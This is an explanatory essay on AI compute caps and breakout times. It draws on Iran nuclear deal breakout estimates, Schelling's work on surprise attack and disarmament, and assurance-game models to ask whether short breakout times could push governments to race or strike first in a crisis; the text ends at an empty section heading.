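# Short AI Breakout Times, Crisis Instability and the Incentive to Act First

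## What is a breakout time, and why does its length matter for AI?

A breakout time is how long a state would need to obtain a dangerous technology forbidden by an agreed limit, once it had decided to abandon that limit. The term comes from nuclear diplomacy, where officials used it to judge how close Iran was to having a bomb. Some researchers now want governments to agree to limit the training of artificial intelligence (AI), which would raise the same worry about how long the others would have to respond if one government walked out. A short breakout time could make a crisis more dangerous. A government that expects no useful warning may prefer to build the forbidden system first, or to attack its rival's data centers. It may also treat an unclear signal as a violation, because a clear one would come too late.

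### What a compute cap would limit

Developers train a modern AI model on computers that work through a very large body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. The model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications, that this takes. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations (a 4 followed by 24 zeros), according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Work on that scale runs on AI chips, specialised processors like Nvidia's H100, which companies connect by the thousand in data centers.

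A compute cap is an agreed limit on how much computing power anyone may use to train AI systems, or on how many AI chips anyone may hold or run unmonitored. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an early draft by Andrea Miotti and a co-author, would ban developing systems above a set amount of compute. Scher and colleagues would limit both training and chips, with no training run above 10²⁴ operations and no cluster larger than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for a US–China agreement, relies more on controlling the chips. The two countries would move almost all their chips into licensed data centers that the other side's auditors could inspect, as the blog Astral Codex Ten explains in *Introducing Plan A*.

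Chips are convenient to limit because they are expensive and specialised, and a frontier model needs thousands of them. Ideas are harder to count, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) points out that better data and algorithms would keep improving models under a cap on training compute.

A breakout here means that a state abandons a cap, either openly or in a way that is quickly discovered, to build a prohibited AI system. Cheating in secret for years on a few hidden chips is not a breakout, although a state could use that work as a head start on one.

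As of early December 2026, no international compute cap exists, despite talk that autumn of slowing AI development. In mid-September President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying America must stay ahead of China, and the executive who had proposed one conceded that a verifiable US–China limit may not be achievable (Hsiao, 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*). The two governments agreed that month to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November Trump and Xi reached an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included it (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). The AI company Anthropic then delayed the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six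 weeks (UA.News, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*), but that decision does not bind any government.

So nobody has measured a breakout from an AI agreement. The nearest case with real numbers is Iran.

### The one-year standard in the Iran deal

Iran's breakout time was the time it would have taken to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb, which the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, puts at 25 kilograms. Natural uranium contains less than one percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium gas at very high speed, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90 percent uranium-235.

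Iran's breakout time was two to three months before an interim accord in 2013. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) attributes this short time to the more than 10,000 centrifuges Iran was running and its stockpile of about 200 kilograms of uranium gas already enriched to 20 percent. Reaching 20 percent takes about nine tenths of the work of reaching weapons grade.

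The 2015 deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, limited Iran to 5,060 operating centrifuges for ten years, and to 3.67 percent enrichment and a stockpile of 300 kilograms of enriched gas for 15 years. Together these limits lengthened the breakout time to about 12 months. In January 2019, US intelligence agencies repeated their judgment that compliance had lengthened the time "from a few months to about one year" (quoted in Arms Control Association, 2021).

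Supporters valued the one-year breakout time because it gave other governments time to respond, but the estimate relied on several assumptions. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), written during the negotiations, objected that the calculation assumed Iran would bring no extra centrifuges into use for a year after expelling inspectors. The American plan was to disconnect the surplus centrifuges and store them, and Iran refused to destroy them. If Iran could reconnect them quickly, the true breakout time was shorter. An AI agreement that left chips under seal on their owner's territory would face the same objection.

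The one-year breakout time was also temporary. The Bipartisan Policy Center, in *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?*, calculated that from the deal's thirteenth year Iran could break out in about ten weeks, even if it had complied until then, because the restrictions would have loosened.

Even with enough uranium for a bomb, Iran would still have had to turn the gas into metal, assemble a device and fit it to a missile. Former US officials thought this might take another year, and according to a leaked Israeli assessment from 2020, the whole effort would take about two years. Counting only the time needed to produce the uranium makes the danger look closer than it is, and the Arms Control Association warns that this can be used to justify a military strike.

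A breakout time measures capacity and leaves intention out. After the United States left the deal in 2018 and restored sanctions, Iran began to exceed the limits, and by June 2020 its breakout time had fallen to between three and six months. Iran announced each step to the inspectors in advance, and the State Department judged that it was not working on a weapon. The time had shrunk by half or more with no visible move toward a bomb. (Iran declared the deal over in October 2025, after that year's Twelve-Day War, according to the encyclopedia article *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*.)

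### Detection, response and the warning margin

Whether a year is long or short depends on what the other governments have to do with it. Detection time is the time from the start of a breakout until other states are confident that it is under way. Response time is the time they need after that to stop the breakout or offset it, whether by sanctions, by force or by restarting their own programs. What remains after subtracting both is the warning margin:

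*warning margin = breakout time − detection time − response time*

Suppose a rival's breakout takes 12 months, and the others need 3 months to detect it and 6 more to respond. They finish with a margin of 3 months. If the breakout takes only 4 months and nothing else changes, the margin falls to minus 5 months. The others detect the breakout one month before it succeeds and complete their response five months after the rival has its system.

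Detection is slower than it sounds, because a suspicious satellite photograph does not amount to confidence. A US government assessment of how to verify the START treaty on long-range nuclear arms separated the collecting of information from the judgment of whether the cheating mattered, and both from having countermeasures ready in time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, carries this over to an AI pause. In his model a paused leader keeps its lead only if the detection delay plus the time needed to restart comes to less than the time a secretly advancing follower needs to catch up. (If the pause is due to end sooner than that, the remaining months of the pause take the place of the two delays.)

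### How short could an AI breakout be?

Dividing the computation a training run needs by the speed of the chips gives a rough idea of how long the run takes. The inputs in this example are assumed for illustration, and the result is not an estimate for any real program. The run needs 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly a hundred times what the open model gpt-oss-120B took, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A hundred thousand chips perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so they finish the run in 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days.

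| Chips in use | Length of the run | Warning margin, with 3 months to detect and 6 to respond |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 4 years | about +39 months |
| 100,000 | about 145 days | about −4 months |
| 1,000,000 | about two weeks | about −8.5 months |

Any error in the inputs carries over to the breakout time. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s need about a week for 10²² operations, or about 10¹⁵ operations a second for each chip. At that speed, the 145 days become 58. The size of the run is much less certain, since nobody knows how much training a really dangerous system would take. The breakout time also depends on which milestone marks its end. A hundred thousand chips at the illustration's speed would pass a legal ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours, but the state running them would have gained very little by breaking the agreement. The useful milestone is a system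 that changes the balance between the rivals, but AI has no fixed quantity that marks this point, as 25 kilograms does for nuclear weapons.

The table leaves out most of what engineers do. Before the run they have to gather chips, data and staff, and perhaps put up a building. Finke cites about 4 months for the fastest completed frontier data center and 12 months for the fastest planned one at the scale of a gigawatt, the output of a large power station. Runs sometimes fail and have to be restarted. A newly trained model then needs post-training, which is further training that enables it to follow instructions and carry out long tasks, and it still has to be deployed in a laboratory or an army. If preparation takes two months, a failed start six weeks and post-training two months (all three are guesses), 145 days becomes about ten months. With 9 months for detection and response, the margin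 changes from clearly negative to slightly positive. Whether the margin is positive or negative can therefore depend on steps whose length no published figure establishes, and a state could complete some of them, such as the building, before it broke any rule.

The estimate also omits factors that would shorten the breakout time. Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability, and an improvement that halved that number would halve the 145 days. AI systems may speed up the search for better algorithms, since they can write the code for experiments and propose which ones to run. This also shortens the weeks-long gaps between steps of a project.

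How much AI is already speeding up AI research is disputed. IFP, an American think tank, reviewed the evidence in 2026 and found support on both sides. On one open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers with a similar time budget. On Anthropic's own benchmarks, its Mythos models follow a new, steeper trend. But Epoch AI, which runs independent benchmarks, saw no recent speedup in general AI progress as of August 2026, and IFP acknowledges that even fully automated research might only maintain the present pace. A government planning for a breakout would still have to consider the faster case, because it may never have seen a rival's best research systems.

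Breakout times also shorten as the stock of chips grows. Gan models a pause in which two countries stop improving their AI but keep installing computing power, which doubles every six months. The weaker country starts six months behind. If it cheated on the first day while the leader kept to the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. After a year of full compliance by both sides it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because a later breakout starts with more chips. A detection system designed on the first day to raise the alarm within a year could take ten months to report a breakout that began a year into the pause, and by then the weaker country would already have caught up. Gan's figures describe a scenario and are not estimates. They also measure the time to catch a rival, which may differ from the time to build a prohibited system. But breakout times would shorten under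 any cap that restricts training and lets chips accumulate.

A fast breakout needs many chips, which are hard to hide, and this favours the defenders. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a summary of a technical paper on the subject, estimates that up to roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents could escape detection without active concealment. Active concealment might raise that figure, but by how much is an open question. A hidden cluster of 10,000 would need about four years for the run in the table. Quick breakouts are therefore likely to be open ones, in which a government seizes the monitored chips on its own soil and expels the inspectors. Detection could then take days, and the outcome would depend on the response.

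### A pause built around a breakout time

Most proposals for a pause set a limit on compute or capability and accept whatever breakout time results. A September 2026 proposal, which its author rushed out before a Trump–Xi summit, chooses the breakout time first. It starts from the Iran deal and sets the limit so that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI. Dangerous AI here means a system that can improve itself without human help or enable attacks with biological weapons.

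The author wants a breakout time longer than Iran's one year because progress in AI speeds up further progress. A strong model helps developers build its successor, whereas enriching 25 pounds of uranium doesn't speed up the enrichment of the next 25. Going from 80 to 100 percent of the way to a dangerous system should therefore take less time than going from 60 to 80. A limit set just below the dangerous level could look safe but leave almost no warning.

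Self-reinforcing progress is also hard to forecast, and this is the better argument for a large target. The author would rather aim for three years and actually get one than aim for one year and get four months. If detection takes 3 months and response takes 6, as in the earlier calculation, the first outcome leaves 3 months to spare and the second falls 5 months short. The author wants at least one actual year because institutions are slow, and many hold their top-level meetings once a year, but admits that this is somewhat arbitrary.

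Negotiators could reach the target breakout time by allowing a strong model and few chips, or a weaker model and more chips, with about the same result. They could also lower the ceiling later if a new algorithm leaked or somebody published a model above the limit. The author believes that self-improving AI is only one to two years away at the current pace, so a freeze at today's frontier would already miss the target. The author therefore suggests that companies destroy the weights of their strongest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6. Models whose weights are public cannot be recalled, and the author estimates that these are only six to eight months behind the frontier. On those figures, falling back to the best public models would give a breakout time of roughly 18 to 32 months at the present speed of research, and limits on chips would have to supply the rest. The estimates are one person's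 judgment, and the researchers who built the destroyed models would still know how they did it.

### Racing first, preemption and preventive attack

A government that fears a negative margin can act early in several ways and for different reasons. In one hypothetical case, states A and B have both accepted a cap. During an unrelated dispute, B turns inspectors away from its largest data center, and trucks begin arriving at night.

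If A starts its own prohibited training run before B does, A is racing first. This ends the agreement, even though no one has used force.

Preemption means acting first because the other side seems about to act. A preempts if it destroys the data center because it believes B will break out within days. A's own rush to train would also be preemptive if A did it for the same reason. The justification for either depends entirely on what B is about to do, and A may have misjudged that from the trucks.

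In a preventive attack, A strikes now to stop B from becoming stronger later, though no attack or breakout by B is imminent. B may have respected every rule, but its chip stock is growing and A calculates that B's breakout time will fall from a year to a few weeks. If A feared an imminent breakout and was considering a preemptive attack, better inspection could calm that fear by showing that the night deliveries were cooling equipment. But inspection would not weaken a preventive motive based on an accurate count of B's chips, and might strengthen it.

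Crisis stability means that neither side gains by acting first during a political crisis. A large warning margin supports it because a government can wait for proof and still respond in time. If the margin is negative, proof comes too late for an effective response, so the government has to decide based on suspicion. Each side can also infer that the other faces the same choice.

A negative margin does not determine what a government will do, though. Acting first must also leave it better off than waiting would, and that depends on what a temporary lead is worth. In Gan's scenario, a weaker country cheats from the first day of a three-year pause and the leader never responds. The weaker country overtakes the leader's frozen models, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first, at about month 40, because it restarts on schedule with far greater research capacity. The cheating benefits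 the weaker country only if it can do something decisive with its lead while the lead lasts.

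## What did nuclear strategists say about short rearmament times?

Nuclear strategists studied the pressure to act before proof arrives. In the 1950s they worried that a surprise attack could destroy American bombers on their airfields and leave the United States unable to strike back. In the 1960s they considered a problem closer to the one an AI agreement raises. They asked whether a crisis would set off a race to rearm if every country gave up its nuclear weapons but kept the knowledge and equipment to rebuild them. The American economist Thomas Schelling wrote about both problems, and much of the later debate responds to his arguments.

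### Each side fears the other's fear

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two governments that both preferred peace could still reason themselves into a war. The paper became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), first published in 1960. The chapter begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave, but the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to. The householder can guess this, which gives him a reason to shoot first. The burglar can guess that too, and each further guess seems to add a reason to fire.

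Schelling tested whether this happens to players who calculate correctly. He gave each side a value of 1 for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for suffering one, and 0 if both attack at once. With these values neither side gains from war. He then added a probability P, known to both, that the other side attacks anyway, through error or irrationality. Leaving out a side's own risk of attacking by mistake, which does not affect the comparison, its choice looks like this:

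*value of waiting = (1 − P) × 1 + P × (−0.5)*

*value of attacking = (1 − P) × 0.5 + P × 0*

If P is 0.2, waiting is worth 0.7 and attacking 0.4, so the side waits. If P is 0.8, waiting is worth −0.2 and attacking 0.1, so it attacks. The choice flips at P = 0.5, or more generally at P = 1 − h, where h is the value of a successful surprise attack. A side that would gain more from surprise therefore needs less suspicion to start a war.

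Schelling found, contrary to his initial intuition, that mutual suspicion does not gradually enlarge a known risk. If the risk on each side is below the threshold, both can see that neither has a reason to attack, and further layers of suspicion do not raise the risk. If one side's risk is above the threshold, the other attacks in self-defense, and war is certain.

A recurring risk accumulates over a long crisis. If each turn carries a 10 percent chance of irrational attack, the chance of at least one such attack over seven turns is 52 percent. This exceeds the threshold, so a rational player who foresees it attacks at once.

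Schelling did find a version of the spiral when he modeled two sides whose warning systems could miss a real attack or raise a false alarm. For a given budget, reducing one error increases the other. A side that feels more threatened will accept weaker evidence before it retaliates. This makes it more likely to attack on a false alarm, which puts its rival in greater danger and leads the rival to accept weaker evidence too. The process may level off or keep escalating, depending on the values assumed in the model. Even if it levels off, both sides are worse off than if they had agreed to require stronger evidence. But they would struggle to enforce such an agreement, because inspectors cannot observe how sure a commander would need to be before retaliating in the future.

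Under a compute cap, the matching choice is how much proof a government requires before it responds to a suspected breakout. A shorter breakout time leaves less time to collect proof, which pushes both sides to require less of it.

The model also implies that a state can gain by making its own surprise attacks less likely to succeed. Suppose a state values victory at 1.5 and peace at 1. If surprise always worked, it would attack. If surprise works only one time in three, an attack is worth 0.5 on average, and the threshold returns to 0.5. The state benefits if its rival can see this, because the rival then has less reason to strike first. Schelling compared this to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. By the same reasoning, a government with a very short AI breakout time might make itself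 safer by lengthening that time in a way its rivals can verify.

### The railways of 1914

Schelling's main historical example was the start of the First World War. Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026) reproduces long passages from *Arms and Influence* (1966), where he discussed it. The continental armies of 1914 relied on large reserves, and railways had to carry the men, horses and ammunition to the frontier within days. An army that arrived first could attack an unready enemy. The timetables were so intricate that stopping them halfway would have caused chaos. Countries prepared to defend themselves by taking the same steps they would take to attack.

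Russia had no safe option. Full mobilization might have been prudent against Germany, but it would also have threatened Germany and might have provoked it to mobilize. Partial mobilization against Austria would not have threatened Germany, but Russia could not have converted it into full mobilization if Germany attacked. Schelling called this danger mutual alarm, in which each side's precautions frighten the other into taking its own.

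He contrasted 1914 with an imaginary Europe in which a hundred miles of rough water separated every country from its worst enemy. Defenders could have sunk the invaders' troopships on the way, so nobody would have gained by moving first, even if the political quarrels had been the same.

Nuclear bombers had a problem like that of the railways. They were safer in the air than on the ground, but they could not stay up for long. When they came back, they needed fuel and their crews were tired, so they were less ready than before they took off. A government that had launched them as a precaution would soon have to use them or accept a period of weakness. Schelling therefore favoured weapons that could survive an attack without needing warning, such as missiles on submarines. If both sides have them, each can follow the rule "When in doubt, wait."

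The technical part of an AI mobilization is easier to reverse than the railway timetables were, but the political part may not be. Engineers save copies of a model as they train it, so a government could pause a training run during negotiations and resume it later without losing much. Expelling inspectors or publicly announcing that the cap no longer applied would be harder to undo.

### Disarmament leaves a race to rearm

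In a 1960 essay, *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (reprinted 2005), Schelling argued that enemies share an interest in reducing the advantage of striking first, because that advantage makes war more likely even when both sides have it. He did not accept that fewer weapons always meant more safety, and left open whether reducing this advantage called for more weapons, fewer weapons or different ones. Two years later, *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament* applied the same kind of reasoning to a world without arms.

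Schelling's *Arms and Influence* draws on American experience. In September 1939 the United States had almost none of the munitions it would later use in the Second World War, which delayed its part in the war but did not prevent it. If two enemies had no nuclear weapons, Schelling reasoned, the one that expected to build a few dozen megatons first would expect to dominate the other. (A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT.) The gap between their rearmament times could be decisive whether rebuilding took days or months, so it could matter more than how long either side took.

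The places where a country could rebuild nuclear weapons would then become the most important targets in any war. High explosives, commandos or saboteurs might be enough to destroy them, without nuclear weapons. A country could win by protecting its own facilities and destroying the enemy's, without defeating the enemy's army. Schelling also doubted that an international force could stop a major power from rearming, because nobody would believe its threat to use nuclear weapons against a country that had merely begun to build some.

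Schelling (2009) returned to the subject in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, after four former American officials, including Henry Kissinger, revived the idea of abolishing nuclear weapons. He argued that a country "has" the bomb to the extent that it can produce one on some schedule. He compared this to Switzerland, which he wrote does not really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. The first two American bombs took about five years. India, which had already built weapons, might need a few weeks to make new ones. Countries would still be able to rebuild on such schedules after a treaty abolished the weapons.

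In Schelling's scenario, a major war begins or looks likely. Every responsible government has to assume that the others will start rebuilding nuclear weapons, so it starts too. The first to finish might bomb its enemies' rebuilding sites while it made more weapons. It might instead threaten a nuclear attack unless they let in teams to find and dismantle their programs, or strike at their leaders and demand surrender. Each government would see its own actions as self-defense. Schelling concluded that this would be "a nervous world" in which a dozen or so countries kept rebuilding plans on a hair trigger, with targets picked out and drills rehearsed.

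This is only a scenario, and Schelling himself complained that nobody seemed to have worked through such cases properly. He worried most about war, or the expectation of war, rather than a government choosing to cheat in calm times. For AI, this suggests asking how long a breakout would take during a military crisis, when governments would accept costs and risks that they would refuse in peacetime.

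### Why small numbers make cheating matter more

A very low arms limit can be less stable than a higher one. In an example from *The Strategy of Conflict*, a country believes it can deter an attack if 100 of its missiles would survive. The attacker fires all its missiles at once, and each has an even chance of destroying its target.

| Missiles the defender has | Share the attacker must destroy | Missiles the attacker needs |
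|---|---|---|
| 200 | just over half | just over 200 |
| 400 | just over three quarters | more than 800 |
| 800 | just over seven eighths | more than 2,400 |

If a treaty allows each side 200 missiles, a few hidden ones could be enough for a disabling attack. With a limit of 800 each, a cheater would need more than 1,600 extra missiles, which would be much harder to hide or build quickly. At high numbers, neither side has to panic when it falls slightly behind. Schelling warned that the example was too simple to be a strong argument for arms races, but it showed that cutting weapons does not automatically bring stability. The problem is worst at zero, because nobody could retaliate against a rival with a handful of bombs.

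Part of this carries over to a compute cap. By the earlier estimate, roughly 10,000 chips might escape detection. They would add 1 percent to a legal stock of a million chips, but 50 percent to a legal stock of 20,000. Hidden chips therefore matter more under a low cap, and inspectors would have to find smaller numbers of them.

But a large legal stock of chips speeds up an open breakout, as the earlier table of run lengths showed, whereas a large missile force in this example does not. A large stock of chips also does not protect its owner from a rival's training run the way surviving missiles deter an attack. It helps mainly if the owner would answer a breakout by starting its own run, and the case for deterrence without weapons depends on that kind of response.

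### Deterrence without weapons

The American journalist Jonathan Schell accepted that nobody could abolish the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons, and he thought this knowledge could keep a disarmed world safe. In *The Abolition* (1984) he proposed "weaponless deterrence". If one country began to rebuild its weapons, its rivals would do the same, bringing back the kind of nuclear standoff that the disarmament agreement had ended. A country that expected this would have no reason to start. Schell also wanted countries to keep defences, so that a country that had secretly kept a few bombs could not win quickly.

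In the 1990s the American security scholar Michael Mazarr developed a related idea that he called virtual nuclear arsenals. Countries would take their weapons apart, store the pieces separately under monitoring, and openly keep the ability to reassemble them. Both proposals use latency, the ability to build a weapon quickly without yet having one, as the deterrent.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why this could work. Countries A and B each need 8 weeks to rebuild, and each would detect the other's attempt after 1 week. If A breaks out, it has its first weapons in week 8 and B has its own in week 9. By the formula in the previous section, B's warning margin is 8 − 1 − 8, or minus 1 week, but A has gained only one week. The breakout was pointless if A's first few weapons cannot destroy B's scattered workshops in that week. Both countries have also had two months to negotiate, whereas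 leaders facing incoming missiles have minutes.

If B instead needs 20 weeks to rebuild, its margin is minus 13 weeks, and A has those 13 weeks to attack or threaten it. So a short rebuilding time is not dangerous in itself, because when both sides have one, each can also respond sooner.

Schelling was closer to this view than his "nervous world" suggests. In the 2009 essay he allowed that countries might deter each other from rearming by making it known that they would promptly do the same. He also imagined rivals in a crisis agreeing to rebuild small arsenals together while the disarmament inspectors kept watching. In the 1960 essay he pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped nuclear tests for some time without a written agreement. Each side probably held back partly because the other would resume testing if it saw its rival do so. The threat of a matching response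 could also support a compute cap.

The main weakness of a virtual arsenal is that it might not survive an attack. Schelling objected in 2009 to plans for storing warheads away from their missiles, because an attacker could then disable a weapon by destroying the missile, the warhead or the transport between them. Putting the warheads in a few central stores would give the attacker fewer places to hit, and inspection would reveal where they were. He had already noted in *The Strategy of Conflict* that inspection can reassure a rival but may also show it exactly what to bomb. Monitoring that made a virtual arsenal trustworthy would also make it easier to attack, unless its owner had protected the sites or spread them widely.

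Strategists disagreed about how hard it was to achieve that kind of safety even with finished weapons. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959), Albert Wohlstetter of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, called the nuclear balance precarious and argued that deterrence would take continuous effort and hard choices. Others thought a few surviving bombs would be enough to deter an attack. Those who agree with Wohlstetter have more reason to doubt that workshops and blueprints could deter anyone.

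### Objections to Schelling's premises

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, published a direct reply to Schelling's 2009 essay. In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, Bollfrass (2009) argued that Schelling had overrated what a handful of nuclear weapons can do. Following the historian Ward Wilson, he wrote that destroying cities does not win wars. In the American Civil War, Union forces burned Atlanta and captured the Confederate capital, but the war ended only when the Confederate armies were surrounded and faced certain defeat. The race to build the first few bombs matters less if those bombs would not settle a war.

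Bollfrass also argued that a disarmed world would differ politically from today's. The great powers would not have given up their weapons unless they had stopped believing in the weapons' power, improved their relations and set up a system for responding quickly to violations with conventional forces. Governments would still have plans to rearm, but they would weigh the drawbacks before using them. He also thought that only the United States and Russia could hide material for a bomb, whereas Schelling believed that every major power could.

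The military part of this reply is stronger than the political part. A few bombs may not defeat an army, but Schelling mostly had in mind using them to destroy the rival's rebuilding sites or frighten its government into surrender. Good relations at the signing of a treaty may not last, and Schelling's scenario begins after they have broken down.

Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, makes a broader criticism of strategic stability, the goal of a military balance in which neither side gains by attacking first. He finds that strategists never agreed on a definition and that some of the history behind the idea is wrong. Most historians now think that deliberate political decisions, not railway timetables alone, led to war in 1914. This weakens Schelling's favourite example but does not refute his model, which needs only an advantage in going first and a large enough fear that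 the other side will. It does cast doubt on how often those conditions have been decisive.

Gavin also points out that Schelling wanted stability and coercion at the same time. During the 1961 Berlin crisis, Schelling sent President Kennedy a memo on how to use nuclear weapons to raise the risk until the Soviet Union backed down. The United States never fully accepted stability as a goal, because it wanted its arsenal to protect allies as well as itself. A government might similarly want to keep a short AI breakout time as a bargaining tool, even if it understood that this made a crisis more dangerous.

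Limits can also shift competition to whatever they don't cover. After the arms treaties of 1972, both superpowers kept to the agreed numbers but spent heavily on better weapons. The United States paid for more accurate missiles and stealthier aircraft, which arguably made a first strike more tempting. A compute cap could similarly shift competition to algorithms. Gavin concludes that diplomacy has to settle political disputes before limits on technology can do much good, and briefly applies this lesson to AI.

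Schelling also expressed a reservation in *Arms and Influence*, where he suggested that some instability can make governments more careful, as passengers sit more quietly in a canoe than in a rowboat. If so, a short breakout time might discourage the disputes that lead to a crisis, even though it would make a crisis worse if one occurred.

### Would stable latency be possible for AI?

The answer to the dispute over latency depends on four conditions: whether rivals can rebuild equally fast, whether their facilities would survive an attack, how valuable the first few weapons are, and how good the rivals' political relations are. AI differs from nuclear weapons on all four.

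Equal rebuilding times look unlikely for AI and would be hard to maintain. Countries differ in their chips, their engineers and their companies' secret methods. AI chips are also in everyday civilian use, so a country can shorten its breakout time by expanding ordinary business, without breaking any rule. It could also move chips from serving customers to training, without having to build a weapons plant.

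AI's ability to speed up its own development makes equality still more fragile. Suppose a breakout takes 12 months of work at today's pace, and research doubles in speed at the halfway point. A country that starts first finishes in 9 months, and a rival that starts one month later finishes one month later. But a month after the leader passes the halfway point, the rival is two months of work behind instead of one, so it can fall further behind in ability even though its delay is still one month.

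**Survivable facilities.** Civilian use makes AI capacity harder to destroy, because chips are spread across many companies and countries rather than concentrated in a few weapons plants, and copies of a model's weights can be stored in many places. An attack would also disrupt ordinary services, which might make a government hesitate. A cap could undo much of this protection if, like Plan A, it gathered the chips in inspected data centers, since each country would then know where to strike. A cap that left more chips dispersed would protect them better but make cheating harder to detect.

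Schelling and Bollfrass could use Hiroshima and Nagasaki to argue about the value of the first few nuclear weapons. Nobody knows how much of an advantage the first dangerous AI system would give, or whether a lead of a few weeks would matter. It would matter greatly if it let one country impose its will on its rivals, including those with nuclear weapons. Self-improving AI makes this more plausible, but not certain. Unlike the countries in Schelling's disarmed world, the United States and China would still have nuclear weapons under a compute cap, so the loser of an AI race could threaten retaliation unless the new system gave the winner a way to disarm it.

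Political relations do not currently favor a cap, as Trump's rejection of a slowdown showed. Schelling argued in 1960 that enemies can limit arms without trusting each other, so poor relations do not rule one out. But a cap signed soon would probably come without the improved relations that Bollfrass's reply depends on. The American exit from the Iran deal shows that politics can end an agreement while its technical limits still work.

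## Why might a government race first in a crisis?

Suppose the United States and China have both accepted a compute cap when a confrontation over Taiwan begins. Neither government wants the cap to collapse, because each expects an open AI race to be costly and dangerous. But each has to consider that the other might restart training to gain an edge in the dispute. If that would leave a government badly exposed, it may restart first, even though it would have kept the cap if it had trusted its rival to do the same.

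### The assurance game

Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. The second name comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who imagined two hunters choosing between a stag and a hare. They catch the stag only if both go after it, but either can catch a hare alone, so a hunter who doubts his partner chooses the hare. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) uses the same game to explain how two states that both prefer peace can end up in conflict.

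Under a cap, each government chooses to hold, which means keeping to the limit, or to race. How well it does depends on both choices:

- R is the value to it if both hold.
- T is the value if it races alone.
- P is the value if both race.
- S is the value if only its rival races.

In an assurance game R is higher than T, so a government that is sure of its rival's restraint prefers to hold. P is also higher than S, so a government that is sure its rival will race prefers to race too. In between, the choice depends on q, the probability it gives to its rival holding:

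*value of holding = q × R + (1 − q) × S*

*value of racing = q × T + (1 − q) × P*

Holding is the better choice when q is above a threshold, q\*:

*q\* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))*

A government loses R − T if it races when its rival would have held, and P − S if it holds while its rival races. The larger the second loss is relative to the first, the more confident the government must be that its rival will hold before holding is the better choice. Schelling's surprise-attack game has the same structure, and putting his values into the formula gives his threshold of 50 percent.

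The breakout time enters through T and S. If a breakout takes years, the rival notices and catches up, so racing alone gains little and holding costs little. If it takes weeks, the lone racer may finish before anyone can respond. These invented numbers show the difference:

| | R | T | P | S | Confidence needed (q\*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long breakout time | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| Short breakout time | 10 | 9 | 3 | −5 | 89% |

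In both rows, the government would rather keep the cap than race alone, and an open race is worth the same in each. But a government that is 80 percent sure its rival will keep the cap should keep it too in the first row and race in the second. With the short breakout time, racing is worth 7.8 on average, compared with 7 for keeping the cap.

The cap survives only if each government is confident enough that the other will hold to it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that being known as peaceful does not help a state that distrusts its rival. Suppose everybody knows that Washington would like to hold to the cap, but Washington thinks there is a 70 percent chance that Beijing will do the same. With the short breakout time, Washington will race. Beijing can work this out, so it races too, even if it believes Washington's intentions are peaceful.

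### What a crisis does to confidence

A crisis can lower q even if neither side's chips change. Acemoglu and Wolitzky use Taiwan to show how two governments can each believe that the other is changing the status quo. At a security conference in 2022, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin said that American policy on Taiwan had not changed but China's had. The Chinese defense minister, Wei Fenghe, blamed Taiwanese independence forces and outsiders. Most Americans thought House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to the island fitted existing policy, while China considered it a serious escalation. Governments that disagree about who is upsetting the status quo will probably also disagree about whose behavior has put the cap at risk.

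A crisis may also change the payoffs. Falling behind in AI is worse for a country that might be at war within weeks, which lowers S. A lead is worth more if it could help win the confrontation, which raises T. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a war there could leave each side dependent on the chips it already had.

Trust is hard to rebuild during a crisis. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports on role-playing exercises in which the best outcomes depended on strong verification and on trust built over years.

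American officials might also underestimate China's restraint. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that so far only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If Chinese leaders don't expect winning such a race to give them a decisive advantage, they have less reason to break out than Americans assume. But public statements are weak evidence of secret plans, and Beijing might still race because it fears that Washington will.

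### Do people behave as the formula suggests?

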